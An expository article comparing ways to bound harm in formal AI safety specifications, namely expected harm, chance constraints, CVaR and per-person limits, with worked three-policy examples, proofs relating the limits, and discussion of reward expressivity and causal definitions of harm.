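# Expected-harm, tail-risk and per-person limits in formal safety specifications

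## Four ways to limit harm in a safety specification

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. Control engineers routinely write such statements for drones, robots and medical devices, then try to prove that a design satisfies them. The simplest kind forbids an outcome, such as a drone leaving a given region. But when an AI system acts among people, in situations nobody can fully predict, a ban on all harm will often prevent it from doing anything useful. The specification's writers then have to allow some risk of harm and set a numerical limit on it.

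Choosing what a harm limit measures is separate from choosing how large it is. The limit can apply to the average total harm, the probability that harm exceeds some threshold, the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases, or the harm to any one person. These measures roughly agree for many systems. They differ when harm is concentrated in a few people or a few disastrous outcomes, which are the cases that people who worry about safety tend to have in mind.

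### The guaranteed-safe framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name guaranteed safe AI to a family of research agendas that share three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change the world. The safety specification states which of those changes are acceptable. The verifier proves, or at least bounds, how far the system meets the specification in the world model. The paper argues for this approach on the grounds that tests can expose failures but cannot show that none remain. It points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

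Ordinary software verification often doesn't need a world model. Proving that a program sorts a list requires only the program, its inputs and its outputs. But whether a chatbot's medical advice harms anyone depends on the patient who follows it, so a specification about harm needs a model of how the output affects what happens afterwards. The model can be incomplete, but it must be detailed enough to express the specification. For example, a limit on harm to each person requires a model that represents individual people.

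Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version. A policy $\pi$ takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It is a set, rather than a single distribution, so that modellers can admit that they do not know the probabilities. With $\Pi$ for all policies and $M$ for all world models, a safety specification is any function

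$$\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1].$$

The verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set".

This definition is broad enough to cover every limit discussed below, and it doesn't imply that any of them is better than the others. For example, $\psi$ can be the expected number of injuries divided by the size of the population, with all values from 0 to 0.001 permissible. It can also be the probability that five or more people get hurt, or the highest risk that any individual runs. A specification can require several limits at once by setting $\psi$ to 0 when all of them hold and 1 otherwise.

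Its one real restriction is that the score must be bounded. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the system has nothing left to gain by optimising further. The number of people injured in a fixed population is already bounded by the population's size. For harms without a natural ceiling, such as financial loss, someone must first set a ceiling or a threshold.

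The main text of the paper says the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", ideally settled by collective deliberation. The closest it comes to a worked example is a passing mention of the societal risk curve, which shows how often per year society will accept adverse events of each magnitude. The curve already favors limits on total harm over per-person limits, because it counts how many people an event harms but leaves out which people they are.

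*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, uses a distinction from systems engineering. Verification checks whether a system was built correctly, while validation checks whether it was the right system to build, including whether it had the right specification. Choosing among limits on harm is a matter of validation. Verification can be flawless even if the limit permits something that the people who wrote it would have found appalling.

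The choice also matters more as formal proofs become easier to produce, because more of the trust then rests on what they prove. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described formal proof as requiring a lot of specialised labour even for fairly simple properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, although proving properties of code is still far from proving claims about injuries in a population.

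Current practice offers little guidance on which kind of limit to choose. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk management starts with explicit methods for setting tolerable levels of risk, whereas developers of the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds, which require certain safeguards once a model can do a certain thing. A capability threshold is not a limit on harm in any of the senses below.

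### The limits and their formulas

Number the people from 1 to $N$. Write $h_i \ge 0$ for the harm to person $i$ over one run of the system, and

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

for the total. Both are random quantities, because the world model gives probabilities over what happens. (Where it gives a set of distributions, the cautious reading is that a limit must hold under every one of them.) What counts as harm is a hard question in its own right. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a causal answer, on which an event does harm if it brings about a worse-than-default outcome that some alternative would have improved on. The formulas work with any nonnegative number.

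An expected-harm limit bounds the average total over possible outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le b.$$

A limit on expected harm is widely used in safe reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward while holding some measure of cost down. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) catalogue seven common ways to write a safety constraint and count the bound on expected cumulative cost among the most popular. They explain that it is convenient because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so one can add the two with a weight between them and reuse the standard algorithms. This works because averages add up, but the same property makes the limit weak. The expected total harm $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the sum of each person's expected harm $\mathbb{E}[h_i]$, so the limit constrains only the sum and permits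 any division of it among people and among outcomes.

A chance constraint bounds the probability that harm reaches a stated threshold $k$:

$$P(T \ge k) \le \varepsilon.$$

Most work in the guaranteed-safe tradition takes roughly this form. The largest programme built on the framework is Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The example specification in its founding thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was an upper bound on the probability of "significantly unsafe consequences". In the second version of the thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann moves £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof because AI progressed faster than expected. The example specification is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, now measured against what would have happened had the system done nothing. Ammann says that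 such specifications involve choices about acceptable risk, and devotes a strand of research to how the people affected might deliberate over them.

Yoshua Bengio's group does the same in its work on guardrails, which are checks that block an AI's action when the predicted risk is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) represents harm as a yes-or-no variable, $H = 1$ or $H = 0$, and derives upper bounds on the probability that $H = 1$ when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. The paper presents this as a strength because the mathematics works with any definition of harm. $H$ could stand for "five or more people get hurt" or for "the patient in bed 12 gets hurt", and the bounds would hold either way. But a yes-or-no variable doesn't measure how much harm occurs, and whoever defines it decides whether it covers the patient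 in bed 12.

More recently Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have the guardrail compare acting with abstaining. If $p$ is the predicted probability of harm when the system releases an answer and $p_0$ the probability when it withholds one, the rule is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \le \lambda$$

for some threshold $\lambda$. With $\lambda = \log 2$ an answer may at most double the odds of harm, so a background probability of 0.001 could rise to about 0.002. This charges the system only for the risk it adds. It is still a limit on the probability of one event, though, and the safety theorem that goes with it concerns harms that would take many coordinated errors of prediction to bring about. Honest, uncoordinated mistakes fall outside its scope.

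A chance constraint has a gap that finance ran into long ago: once harm has passed the threshold, it makes no difference how far. An outcome with five injuries and an outcome with five thousand count the same against $P(T \ge 5)$. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, closes the gap by averaging the harm over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. To compute it, line up the outcomes from worst to best, take them in order until their probabilities add up to $\alpha$ (counting only part of the last one if need be), and average the harm over what you have taken. An equivalent formula is

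$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(T) = \min_{z}\Big\{ z + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(T - z,\, 0)\big] \Big\},$$

and the limit is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(T) \le d$. Here $\alpha$ is the size of the tail; many texts use the letter for one minus that. At $\alpha = 1$ the tail is everything and CVaR is the plain average, while as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the harm in the single worst outcome. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits Rockafellar and Uryasev with the seminal paper on optimising it, written in 2000 for investment portfolios, and describes uses that run from stock shortages to the collision risk of robots.

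All the formulas so far concern $T$. The last kind of limit goes person by person, and it comes in two strengths that are easy to run together. A per-person risk limit bounds each person's expected harm, or each person's probability of harm:

$$\mathbb{E}[h_i] \le r \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A per-person cap bounds each person's harm in every possible outcome:

$$h_i \le c \quad \text{for every } i, \text{ in every outcome.}$$

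The risk limit allows runs of the system in which a person suffers severe harm, provided such runs are improbable enough, while the cap rules them out however improbable they are. Caps make most sense for graded harms, such as lost money or a dose of radiation, where some amount can be tolerable. When harm is all-or-nothing, a cap either forbids it entirely or has no effect.

None of the seven constraints that Wachi and colleagues catalogue has an index for persons. Each depends on one cost per step or one set of unsafe states. An engineer could define a separate cost for each of $N$ people and impose the constraint $N$ times, but the standard formulation does not do this.

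### Three policies with the same expected harm

This example compares three policies for a population of $N = 1{,}000$. An injury counts as a harm of 1, so $T$ is the number of people injured.

- Policy A gives every person a 0.001 chance of injury, independently of everyone else. Think of a medicine with a rare side effect.
- Policy B certainly injures one known person and nobody else, like a hospital scheduler that always drops the same patient.
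- Policy C injures all 1,000 people together with probability 0.001, and otherwise nobody. A controller whose one fault floods the whole town would do this.

The expected number of injuries is exactly 1 in all three cases, so an expected-harm limit either accepts all three or rejects all three, whatever its threshold. The other limits give the following results, with thresholds chosen for illustration.

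| Test | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm: $\mathbb{E}[T] \le 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Chance constraint: $P(T \ge 5) \le 0.005$ | about 0.004 | 0 | 0.001 | none |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ of at most 10 | about 4.4 | 1 | 100 | C |
| Risk to each person of at most 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 for one person | 0.001 | B |
| Cap of zero injury | injuries possible | injury certain | injuries possible | A, B and C |

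The CVaR row gives the average number of injuries in the worst 1% of outcomes. Under policy A, five or more injuries occur with probability 0.0036, and outcomes with exactly four injuries make up the rest of the worst 1%, so the average is 4.4. Under policy C, the disaster makes up a tenth of the worst 1% and the rest has no injuries, so the average is 100. The result depends on the size of the tail. At $\alpha = 0.1$, policy C's average would be exactly 10, which would just meet the limit.

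Policies B and C fail different tests because they concentrate harm in different ways. Under B, the same few people, here a single one, bear most of the expected harm. Under C, most of the expected harm comes from rare outcomes in which many people suffer together. Policy A concentrates harm in neither way. A policy can also do both, for instance by exposing the same hundred people to a shared 1% chance of injury, which again gives an expected total of 1.

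The results in the table depend partly on the numbers chosen. The chance constraint accepts policy C only because its threshold is low and its tolerance generous. If the constraint were $P(T \ge 20) \le 0.0005$, it would reject C and still accept A, under which twenty injuries are practically impossible. But no setting of any single limit in the table accepts A while rejecting both B and C. CVaR rejects B only if the bound is below 1, and such a bound also rejects A, because the average over the worst cases is never below the overall average. A chance constraint can reject B only by limiting the probability of even one injury. To reject C as well, it must hold that probability below 0.001, which rules out A, where the probability is 63%. A per-person risk limit cannot accept A and reject C, because both expose every individual to the same risk. Since injuries here are all-or-nothing, the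 cap rejects either every policy or none.

The total $T$ does not depend on who is injured. If policy B drew its victim by lot, $T$ would still be exactly 1 in every outcome, so every limit on $T$ would give the same verdict, although the risk to the person who was certain to be injured would drop from 1 to 0.001. Combining two chance constraints in the spirit of the societal risk curve, $P(T \ge 1) \le 0.7$ and the limit on twenty injuries, would accept A and reject both B and C. But the first constraint rejects B because someone is certain to be injured, whether or not it is always the same person, so it also rejects the lottery.

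Combining two different kinds of limit is more direct. If the specification requires a CVaR of at most 10 and an individual risk of at most 0.002, only policy A of the three meets both limits. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows this combination, since it accepts either a single specification or a set of them. However, the verifier then has to bound a second quantity.

Risk analysts outside AI have long distinguished societal risk from individual risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critique of how AI developers set risk thresholds, traces the distinction to the risk analyst Chauncey Starr, who observed two ways of valuing risk that often conflict. Societal risk now means the probability of an event with many fatalities, and individual risk means the annual probability that a single person dies. The problem with policy C is societal risk, and the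 problem with policy B is individual risk. The specifications from Safeguarded AI and from Bengio's group bound the probability of a harmful event, which works well for limiting societal risk. They limit individual risk only if someone defines the event separately for each person.

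## Mathematical results on how far one limit enforces another

Proving one limit on harm often proves part of another. A few lines of algebra show how much, and most of them assume that harm is never negative.

### What each limit guarantees about the others

Suppose $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(T) \le c$, meaning that total harm $T$ averages at most $c$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The average over all outcomes can't be higher than the average over the worst ones, so $\mathbb{E}[T] \le c$. The limit also implies $P(T > c) \le \alpha$, because if that probability were larger, every outcome in the worst fraction $\alpha$ would have harm above $c$, and their average would exceed $c$ too.

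Value-at-risk (VaR), an older measure from finance, is the smallest level that losses exceed with probability at most $\alpha$. Requiring a VaR of at most $k$ is the same as the chance constraint $P(T > k) \le \alpha$. Rockafellar and Uryasev could therefore state in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that a portfolio with low CVaR necessarily has low VaR as well.

A CVaR limit also bounds the probability of larger disasters. For any $t > c$, the outcomes with harm of at least $t$ all belong to the worst fraction $\alpha$. They contribute at least $t \cdot P(T \ge t)$ to expected harm, and the whole worst fraction contributes at most $\alpha c$, so $P(T \ge t) \le \alpha c / t$. For example, a CVaR of at most 10 at $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps the probability of 1,000 or more injuries to at most 0.0001.

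An expected-harm limit is much weaker. If $\mathbb{E}[T] \le c$, the same reasoning gives

$$P(T \ge t) \le \frac{c}{t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(T) \le \frac{c}{\alpha}.$$

The first bound is Markov's inequality. The second holds because the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes contributes $\alpha \cdot \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(T)$ to the average, and the remaining outcomes contribute at least zero. Neither bound can be improved without knowing more about $T$, because policy C, which injures all 1,000 people with probability 0.001, attains both. Its expected harm is 1, its probability of 1,000 injuries is $1/1{,}000$, and its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is $1/0.01 = 100$.

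Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, calls constraints that need to hold only on average "generally ridiculous" for matters such as the safety of a building. This is a little too strong for the limits considered here. He has in mind quantities that can be negative, so that good outcomes offset bad ones, whereas nothing offsets an injury in $T$. Because $T$ is never negative, Markov's inequality applies, and a limit on the average of $T$ also limits the probability that $T$ is large, though only loosely.

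A chance constraint does not limit expected harm unless harm is bounded. With 1,000 people and the constraint $P(T \ge 5) \le 0.005$, a policy may injure four people in 99.5% of runs and all 1,000 in the other 0.5%. Its expected harm is 8.98 and its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 502.

Expected harms add up across people, so a ceiling of 0.002 on each person's expected harm permits an expected total of up to $1{,}000 \times 0.002 = 2$. A bound on the total, however, allows all of the harm to fall on one person, as it does under policy B. To guarantee the individual ceiling through the total alone, the specification would have to require $\mathbb{E}[T] \le 0.002$, which is stricter than a bound of 2 by a factor of $N$. Policy A, which exposes everyone to an independent risk of 0.001, meets the individual ceiling, but its expected total of 1 is 500 times the stricter bound.

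The table shows the worst that each of four limits allows when 1,000 people face injuries that count as 1 each. For each entry, some policy attains it, though entries in the same row sometimes require different policies.

| Limit proved | Expected injuries | Probability of 5 or more | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ | Risk to one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}[T] \le 1$ | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 1 |
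| $P(T \ge 5) \le 0.005$ | 8.98 | 0.005 | 502 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.01}(T) \le 10$ | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Risk to each person $\le 0.002$ | 2 | 0.4 | 200 | 0.002 |

The last column is 1 for every limit on the total, so none of the three protects any particular person. The CVaR limit allows policies that always injure five or more people, because a policy that injures exactly ten every time satisfies it. A CVaR limit below 5 would rule out such policies.

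### Computing CVaR and reading it as a worst case

In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, CVaR is the minimum of $z + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(T - z,\, 0)]$ over all choices of $z$. Raising $z$ by a small amount $\delta$ increases the first term by $\delta$ and reduces the second by about $\delta \cdot P(T > z)/\alpha$. This lowers the sum as long as harm exceeds $z$ with probability greater than $\alpha$, so the minimum is at the value-at-risk. For policy A at $\alpha = 0.01$, the best $z$ is 4 and the average excess over 4 is about 0.0043, so CVaR is $4 + 0.0043/0.01$, or about 4.4. For policy C, the best $z$ is 0 and CVaR is $1/0.01 = 100$.

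Every choice of $z$ in the formula gives a valid upper bound on CVaR, so a verifier can prove that CVaR is at most 10 by finding one value of $z$ for which the expression is at most 10. The formula also helps designers. Rockafellar shows that when losses depend linearly on the decision and there are finitely many outcomes, minimising CVaR becomes a linear program, which computers solve routinely. Probability limits are often non-convex and sometimes discontinuous, in which case a tiny change in a design can make the measured risk jump.

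Many descriptions define CVaR more simply, as the average harm given that harm is at or beyond the value-at-risk. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that this definition fails when a single level of harm has positive probability. For example, Policy C's value-at-risk at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 0, so averaging over outcomes with at least that much harm includes every outcome and gives 1. Averaging over outcomes with strictly more harm gives 1,000. The correct answer is 100, because only some of the harmless outcomes belong in the worst 1%.

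A CVaR limit is an expected-harm limit at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches a ban on the worst case as $\alpha$ goes to 0. For policy C, CVaR equals $1/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is at least 0.001, and 1,000 when $\alpha$ is smaller.

CVaR can also be read as an expected harm computed with pessimistic probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(T) = \max_{\xi}\, \mathbb{E}[\xi\, T], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

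Here $\xi$ is a weight on each outcome. An imagined adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the adversary can raise the probability of policy C's disaster from 0.001 to 0.1, which raises expected injuries from 1 to 100. (Rockafellar's tutorial also prints the bound as $1/\alpha$, but it uses $\alpha$ for one minus the size of the tail, so the bound there should be $1/(1-\alpha)$.)

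Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this to systems that act over many steps. Their adversary distorts the probabilities of each step's outcomes, but the product of the distortions along any run may not exceed a budget of $1/\alpha$. With a budget of 100, it could double the probability of bad luck six times in a row ($2^6 = 64$) but not seven ($2^7 = 128$). They proved that CVaR equals the expected cost under the worst distortion within this budget. A CVaR limit checked in one world model is therefore also an expected-harm limit for every world model within that budget of it, which is useful when nobody fully trusts the probabilities. But the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so a disaster with probability zero in the world model stays at zero, and CVaR offers no protection against it.

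### Adding up separately certified parts

Engineers often certify a large system by certifying its parts, but parts that each satisfy a chance constraint can violate it together. Suppose a rule allows at most a 1% probability of 100 or more injuries, and a system has two independent sources of harm, each of which injures 100 people with probability 0.008. Each source satisfies the rule on its own, but the probability that at least one of them causes injuries is $1 - 0.992^2$, or about 1.59%, so the system violates it. At the 1% level, the value-at-risk is 0 for each source and 100 for the pair.

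CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 80 for each source, since the accident makes up 0.8 of the worst 1% of outcomes. For the pair it is about 101, because accidents now make up all of the worst 1%, including a very few in which both sources fail and 200 people are hurt. Certifying the sources separately and adding their CVaRs would give $80 + 80 = 160$, a safe overestimate of the combined figure.

In *Expected Shortfall* (some authors' name for CVaR), Acerbi and Tasche (2001) give a short proof that the CVaR of two sources combined never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs. They consider a long list of equally likely outcomes and pick the $w$ that are worst for the two sources combined. Each source does no more harm in those outcomes than in its own worst $w$. Adding the two sources' harms and dividing by $w$ gives the result, whether or not the sources are independent. Acerbi and Tasche's practical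 concern was a bank whose regulator sets capital requirements branch by branch and needs the total to be enough. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* mentions a related criticism of VaR, that it can reward a large firm for splitting into two smaller ones. A developer whose system fails a chance constraint could similarly submit it as two systems.

The trouble with chance constraints is avoidable if someone plans for it. Whenever $T_1 + T_2 \ge k_1 + k_2$, at least one source has reached its own threshold, so

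$$P(T_1 + T_2 \ge k_1 + k_2) \le P(T_1 \ge k_1) + P(T_2 \ge k_2).$$

A regulator can therefore divide the threshold and the tolerated probability among the parts in advance, and has to divide both. For example, if two systems each injure exactly three people every time, each satisfies $P(T \ge 5) = 0$, but together they injure six every time. With CVaR, the regulator has to divide only one number.

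CVaR loses its advantage when the parts are alternative circumstances instead of sources of harm that operate together. Suppose that half of a system's runs happen by day and always injure 10 people. The other half happen by night and injure 1,000 people with probability 0.0001 and otherwise nobody. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 10 by day and 10 by night, but it is 14.95 over all runs, because the worst 1% of all runs combines the rare night disaster with ordinary days. A verifier therefore can't establish a CVaR limit by checking each case separately. It can establish expected-harm limits and chance constraints that way, because a bound that holds in every case also holds for the average over cases.

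### The case for coherent measures

The property that CVaR has and value-at-risk lacks is subadditivity. It is one of four that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed as requirements for any sensible measure of financial risk. Write $\rho(T)$ for the number that a measure assigns to an uncertain harm $T$. The measure is coherent if it has these properties:

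- Monotonicity: if $T \le T'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(T) \le \rho(T')$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(T + a) = \rho(T) + a$ for any constant $a$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(bT) = b\,\rho(T)$ for any $b \ge 0$.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(T + T') \le \rho(T) + \rho(T')$.

Majumdar and Pavone, in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that robots should meet the same standard. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money, $\rho(T)$, to cover the damage the robot might do. If one robot's damage would cost at least as much as another's in every outcome, its deposit should be at least as large (monotonicity). The deposit for running two robots together should be no more than the sum of their separate deposits (subadditivity).

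They add two further axioms. The first is that if two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for their total should equal the sum of their separate deposits. The second is that a deposit should depend only on the probabilities of the various costs, not on which circumstances cause them. They then cite a theorem that the measures satisfying all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different tail sizes. Expected harm and the worst case are the two extremes of this family.

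They argue mostly by showing that other measures lead to bad decisions. In one example, a robot chooses between two controllers. The first gives a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second gives a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. A robot that minimises value-at-risk (VaR) at the 30% level would choose the second, because 1.99 is less than 2 and the ten billion lies beyond the threshold. Minimising the average plus the variance, a common practice in robotics, can lead a robot to choose a controller whose loss is never lower than the alternative's and sometimes higher, merely because its losses vary less. Banking regulators had already acted on similar worries. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee changed its guidelines in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk.

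The argument is strongest for money, and Majumdar and Pavone assume from the start that all costs are monetary. For money, positive homogeneity amounts to little more than a change of currency. For injuries it is a substantive assumption, because it makes an accident that hurts 1,000 people exactly ten times as bad as an equally likely one that hurts 100. Someone who thinks that losing a whole town is more than proportionally worse would reject it. Rockafellar notes that critics have questioned this axiom, and he also works with a wider class of measures that drops it. Majumdar and Pavone doubt whether subadditivity makes sense for low-level control, for example when a humanoid robot has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target at once, because the two tasks can't be done separately. But injuries from two deployed systems do add up, so the case for subadditivity there is fairly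 solid.

### Averaging over the worst-off people

The same calculation can be applied to people instead of outcomes, by averaging expected harm over the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the population. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon with proposing this in 2019 as a notion of fairness. It amounts to the worst average loss in any subgroup of a given size, and the subgroup doesn't have to be named in advance. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) shows more generally that every coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses can be rewritten as a worst case over subpopulations.

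Let $C_\alpha$ be the average expected harm among the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of $N$ people, with $\alpha N$ a whole number. The worst-off person is one of these $\alpha N$ people, whose expected harms add up to $\alpha N \cdot C_\alpha$, so

$$\max_i \mathbb{E}[h_i] \le \alpha N \cdot C_\alpha.$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the group has ten members. Under policy B, one of them has an expected harm of 1 and the other nine have none, so $C_\alpha = 0.1$ and the bound of 1 is exact. Under policies A and C, everyone's expected harm is 0.001, so $C_\alpha$ is also 0.001.

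A limit of 0.002 on $C_\alpha$ therefore accepts A and C and rejects B, as the per-person risk limit does, but it also accepts a policy that gives one person a risk of 0.02. Guaranteeing that no one's risk exceeds 0.002 requires a limit of 0.0002 on $C_\alpha$, which rejects policy A. The gap between the average risk the limit permits and the individual risk it guarantees has shrunk from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10, and it disappears only when the group consists of one person. At the other end, with $\alpha = 1$, the limit is the expected-harm limit divided by $N$. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) uses the same scale for groups, from the average gap in how well a model serves them to the largest gap.

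Acerbi and Tasche's proof still holds when a list of people replaces the list of outcomes. If two systems serve the same population, the average for the worst-off 1% under both together is at most the sum of the averages for the worst-off 1% under each. However, neither this measure nor the per-person risk limit distinguishes policy C from policy A.

### The cost of a bound based on mean and variance

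Sometimes a verifier knows only the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of total harm. Cantelli's inequality turns these into a bound on the probability of exceeding the mean by some amount $\lambda > 0$:

$$P(T \ge \mu + \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

For the probability of five or more injuries under policies A and C, $\mu = 1$ and $\lambda = 4$. Policy A has a variance of 0.999, which gives a bound of about 0.059, some sixteen times the true probability of about 0.004. Policy C has a variance of 999, which gives a bound of about 0.98, while the true probability is 0.001. The bound is higher for C than for A, although five or more injuries are more likely under A.

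Tangri and Calliess (2026) state in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter than Cantelli's inequality and still hold for every distribution. But Cantelli's inequality doesn't use the fact that harm is nonnegative. Markov's inequality does, and for policy C it gives a bound of 0.2 from the mean alone, so a verifier should compute both bounds and keep the smaller.

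Tangri and Calliess also show that, at the same threshold and tolerance, every policy that passes the Cantelli test passes the CVaR test, and every policy that passes the CVaR test meets the chance constraint. For example, policies A and C both meet the constraint $P(T \ge 5) \le 0.005$. A CVaR below 5 at $\alpha = 0.005$ is enough to prove this, and policy A narrowly passes with a CVaR of 4.86, while policy C fails with 200. The Cantelli test rejects both policies. This is arguably a benefit for policy C, since the chance constraint doesn't account for the size of its disaster, but for policy A the test is simply too conservative. A policy with a mean of 1 would need a variance of at most about 0.08 to pass, a twelfth of policy A's.

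The test is attractive because every run of a system helps to estimate the mean and variance it uses, whereas only rare runs provide information about the tail. Assuming that harm is normally distributed would give a much less conservative answer from the same two numbers, but that answer can be badly wrong. For one of the agents that Tangri and Calliess trained, this assumption underestimated the probability of exceeding the cost limit by a factor of about two million.

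### What a reward function can express

Developers usually have to train a system to respect a limit. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, a function that assigns a number to each state and action regardless of what happened earlier. The return $G$ of a run is the sum of these numbers, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked which aims such a reward can express.

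Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order and $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, their returns must satisfy $G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$ for some constants $a$ and $b > 0$, so the returns can differ only in scale and starting point. Economists model risk aversion with a curved scale, on which each further loss counts for more than the one before. The theorem rules out any such curve. Skalse and Abate check the three standard forms (exponential, isoelastic and quadratic) and find that no Markov reward reproduces any of them.

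A second theorem applies when there are several rewards, such as one for each person who might be harmed. A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on all of them only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. Expected total harm is such a sum, with equal weights. A single reward cannot rank policies by how the worst-off person fares, unless the same person is worst off under every policy. Except in trivial cases, it also cannot express the goal of maximising one reward while holding another above a threshold, so even an expected-harm limit is not equivalent to a single reward. Subtracting weighted harm from the reward is a common method that can push training towards the limit, but it ranks many policies differently.

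These results depend on a strict definition of what it means for a reward to express an aim. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training seldom finds the best one. If only the best policy mattered, and it needed neither memory nor randomness, some reward would always single it out. Their definition also covers runs that cannot happen in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where no state can be reached in two ways, a reward can express any nonlinear rescaling, but the designer has to know the environment in detail and the reward stops working elsewhere.

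Skalse and Abate do not discuss CVaR by name, and their theorem on risk does not strictly cover it, since CVaR and chance constraints treat some different amounts of harm alike. A similar obstacle still applies, because under a threshold of five injuries the fifth matters and the fourth does not, but a reward that ignores the past is the same for both. Specialised algorithms avoid this problem by keeping a record of past events. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) adds a continuous variable to the state, which makes it possible to optimise CVaR with a reward at every step.

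## Thought experiments and axioms about harm that falls on a few people

We can use algebra to work out how far one limit enforces another, but not to decide which limit is morally right. Philosophers, economists and risk analysts have used thought experiments and axioms to argue about which is right. Much of their dispute is over whether harms to different people can be added together at all, and it begins with what counts as harming someone.

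### A causal definition of harm

The formulas for the limits take the harm to each person, $h_i$, as given. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a precise version of the causal account of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch. It uses causal models, in which equations state how each variable depends on the others. It compares an outcome with both an alternative and a default, which is a level of wellbeing that the modeller treats as normal or owed to the person.

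The definition can also count an act as harm even if the victim would have fared no better without it. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The bombing still harms the refugees because the analyst may hold some facts fixed, such as that the rebels never attacked, when asking what would have happened without the bomb.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three researchers turn this into an amount. Let $u(o)$ be the person's utility in the actual outcome, $u(o')$ their utility in the outcome that an alternative would have caused, and $d$ the default. The harm is

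$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d,\, u(o')) - u(o)\big),$$

for whichever alternative makes it largest. For example, Alice owes a customary tip of \$20 but has only \$5 in her wallet. Giving the waiter all \$5 does no harm, because she had no better option, while giving \$1 does \$4 of harm.

The choice of default can change which option is more harmful. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either restores full health (1) or, with probability $p$, kills the patient (0). If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of $p$. If the default is 0.5, because the patient has grown used to the medicine, the medicine causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of $0.5p$. So when $p$ is below 0.5, surgery is less harmful under the first default, and the medicine is less harmful under the second.

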